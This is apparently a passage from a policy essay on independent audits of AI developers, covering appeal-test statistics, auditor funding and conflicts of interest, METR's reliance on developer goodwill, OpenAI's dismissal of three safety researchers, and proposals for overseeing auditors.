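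Developers and auditors need to agree in advance how much weight a second test carries. Suppose the first test wrongly flags 1 percent of honest developers and catches 80 percent of real substitutions. If a finding stands only when an equally good, independent second test confirms it, the two tests together will wrongly flag one honest developer in 10,000 but catch only 64 percent of substitutions. If the second test has enough extra questions to catch 95 percent of substitutions, the two together will catch 76 percent. An appeal should therefore use a larger test than the original audit.

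### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company justifies this by the importance and urgency of the work, and says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement has some merit, because companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and no public fund exists yet, so evaluators would have had to wait a long time for one.

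An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for independence: AI developers should not own or govern evaluators, evaluators should have no other significant business with developers, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports a deal under which Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Anthropic's Claude models, days after it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI. Anthropic also described a joint investment with Accenture in a centre for designing new products. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could damage a product that the rest of Accenture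 was selling.

METR takes no payment for its assessments and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It does accept free computing from the developers it assesses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

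METR describes another kind of dependence, on companies' goodwill for access. During the Hugging Face work, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. In the earlier pilot, it rarely contested redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports. Its experience suggests that changing who pays auditors would solve only part of the problem. Auditors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

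### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also get information from employees who are willing to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 put that willingness in doubt. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said the message to remaining staff was that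 working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described in an open letter. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside organisations. They generally keep such cases private, so outsiders have not seen the evidence.

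A developer would be foolish to let auditors in if it couldn't punish real leaks. But if employees don't know what they may tell an auditor, the cautious ones will say less, whether or not OpenAI was right about these three. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, though with a narrower scope than METR had wanted. A written list of permitted disclosures, agreed before the audit started, would have protected both sides, especially if unsure employees could ask someone outside the management chain.

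### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers. Until such a body exists, they suggest that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for published studies of audit quality. For example, if the studies showed that second auditors overturned one firm's findings on appeal much more often than another's, a hospital could take that into account.

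An auditor's security also needs outside scrutiny, because an auditor with employee-level access holds secrets worth stealing. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and, in a later incident, had probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the developers whose secrets it holds have to take its word for that unless they or an overseer can inspect its records.
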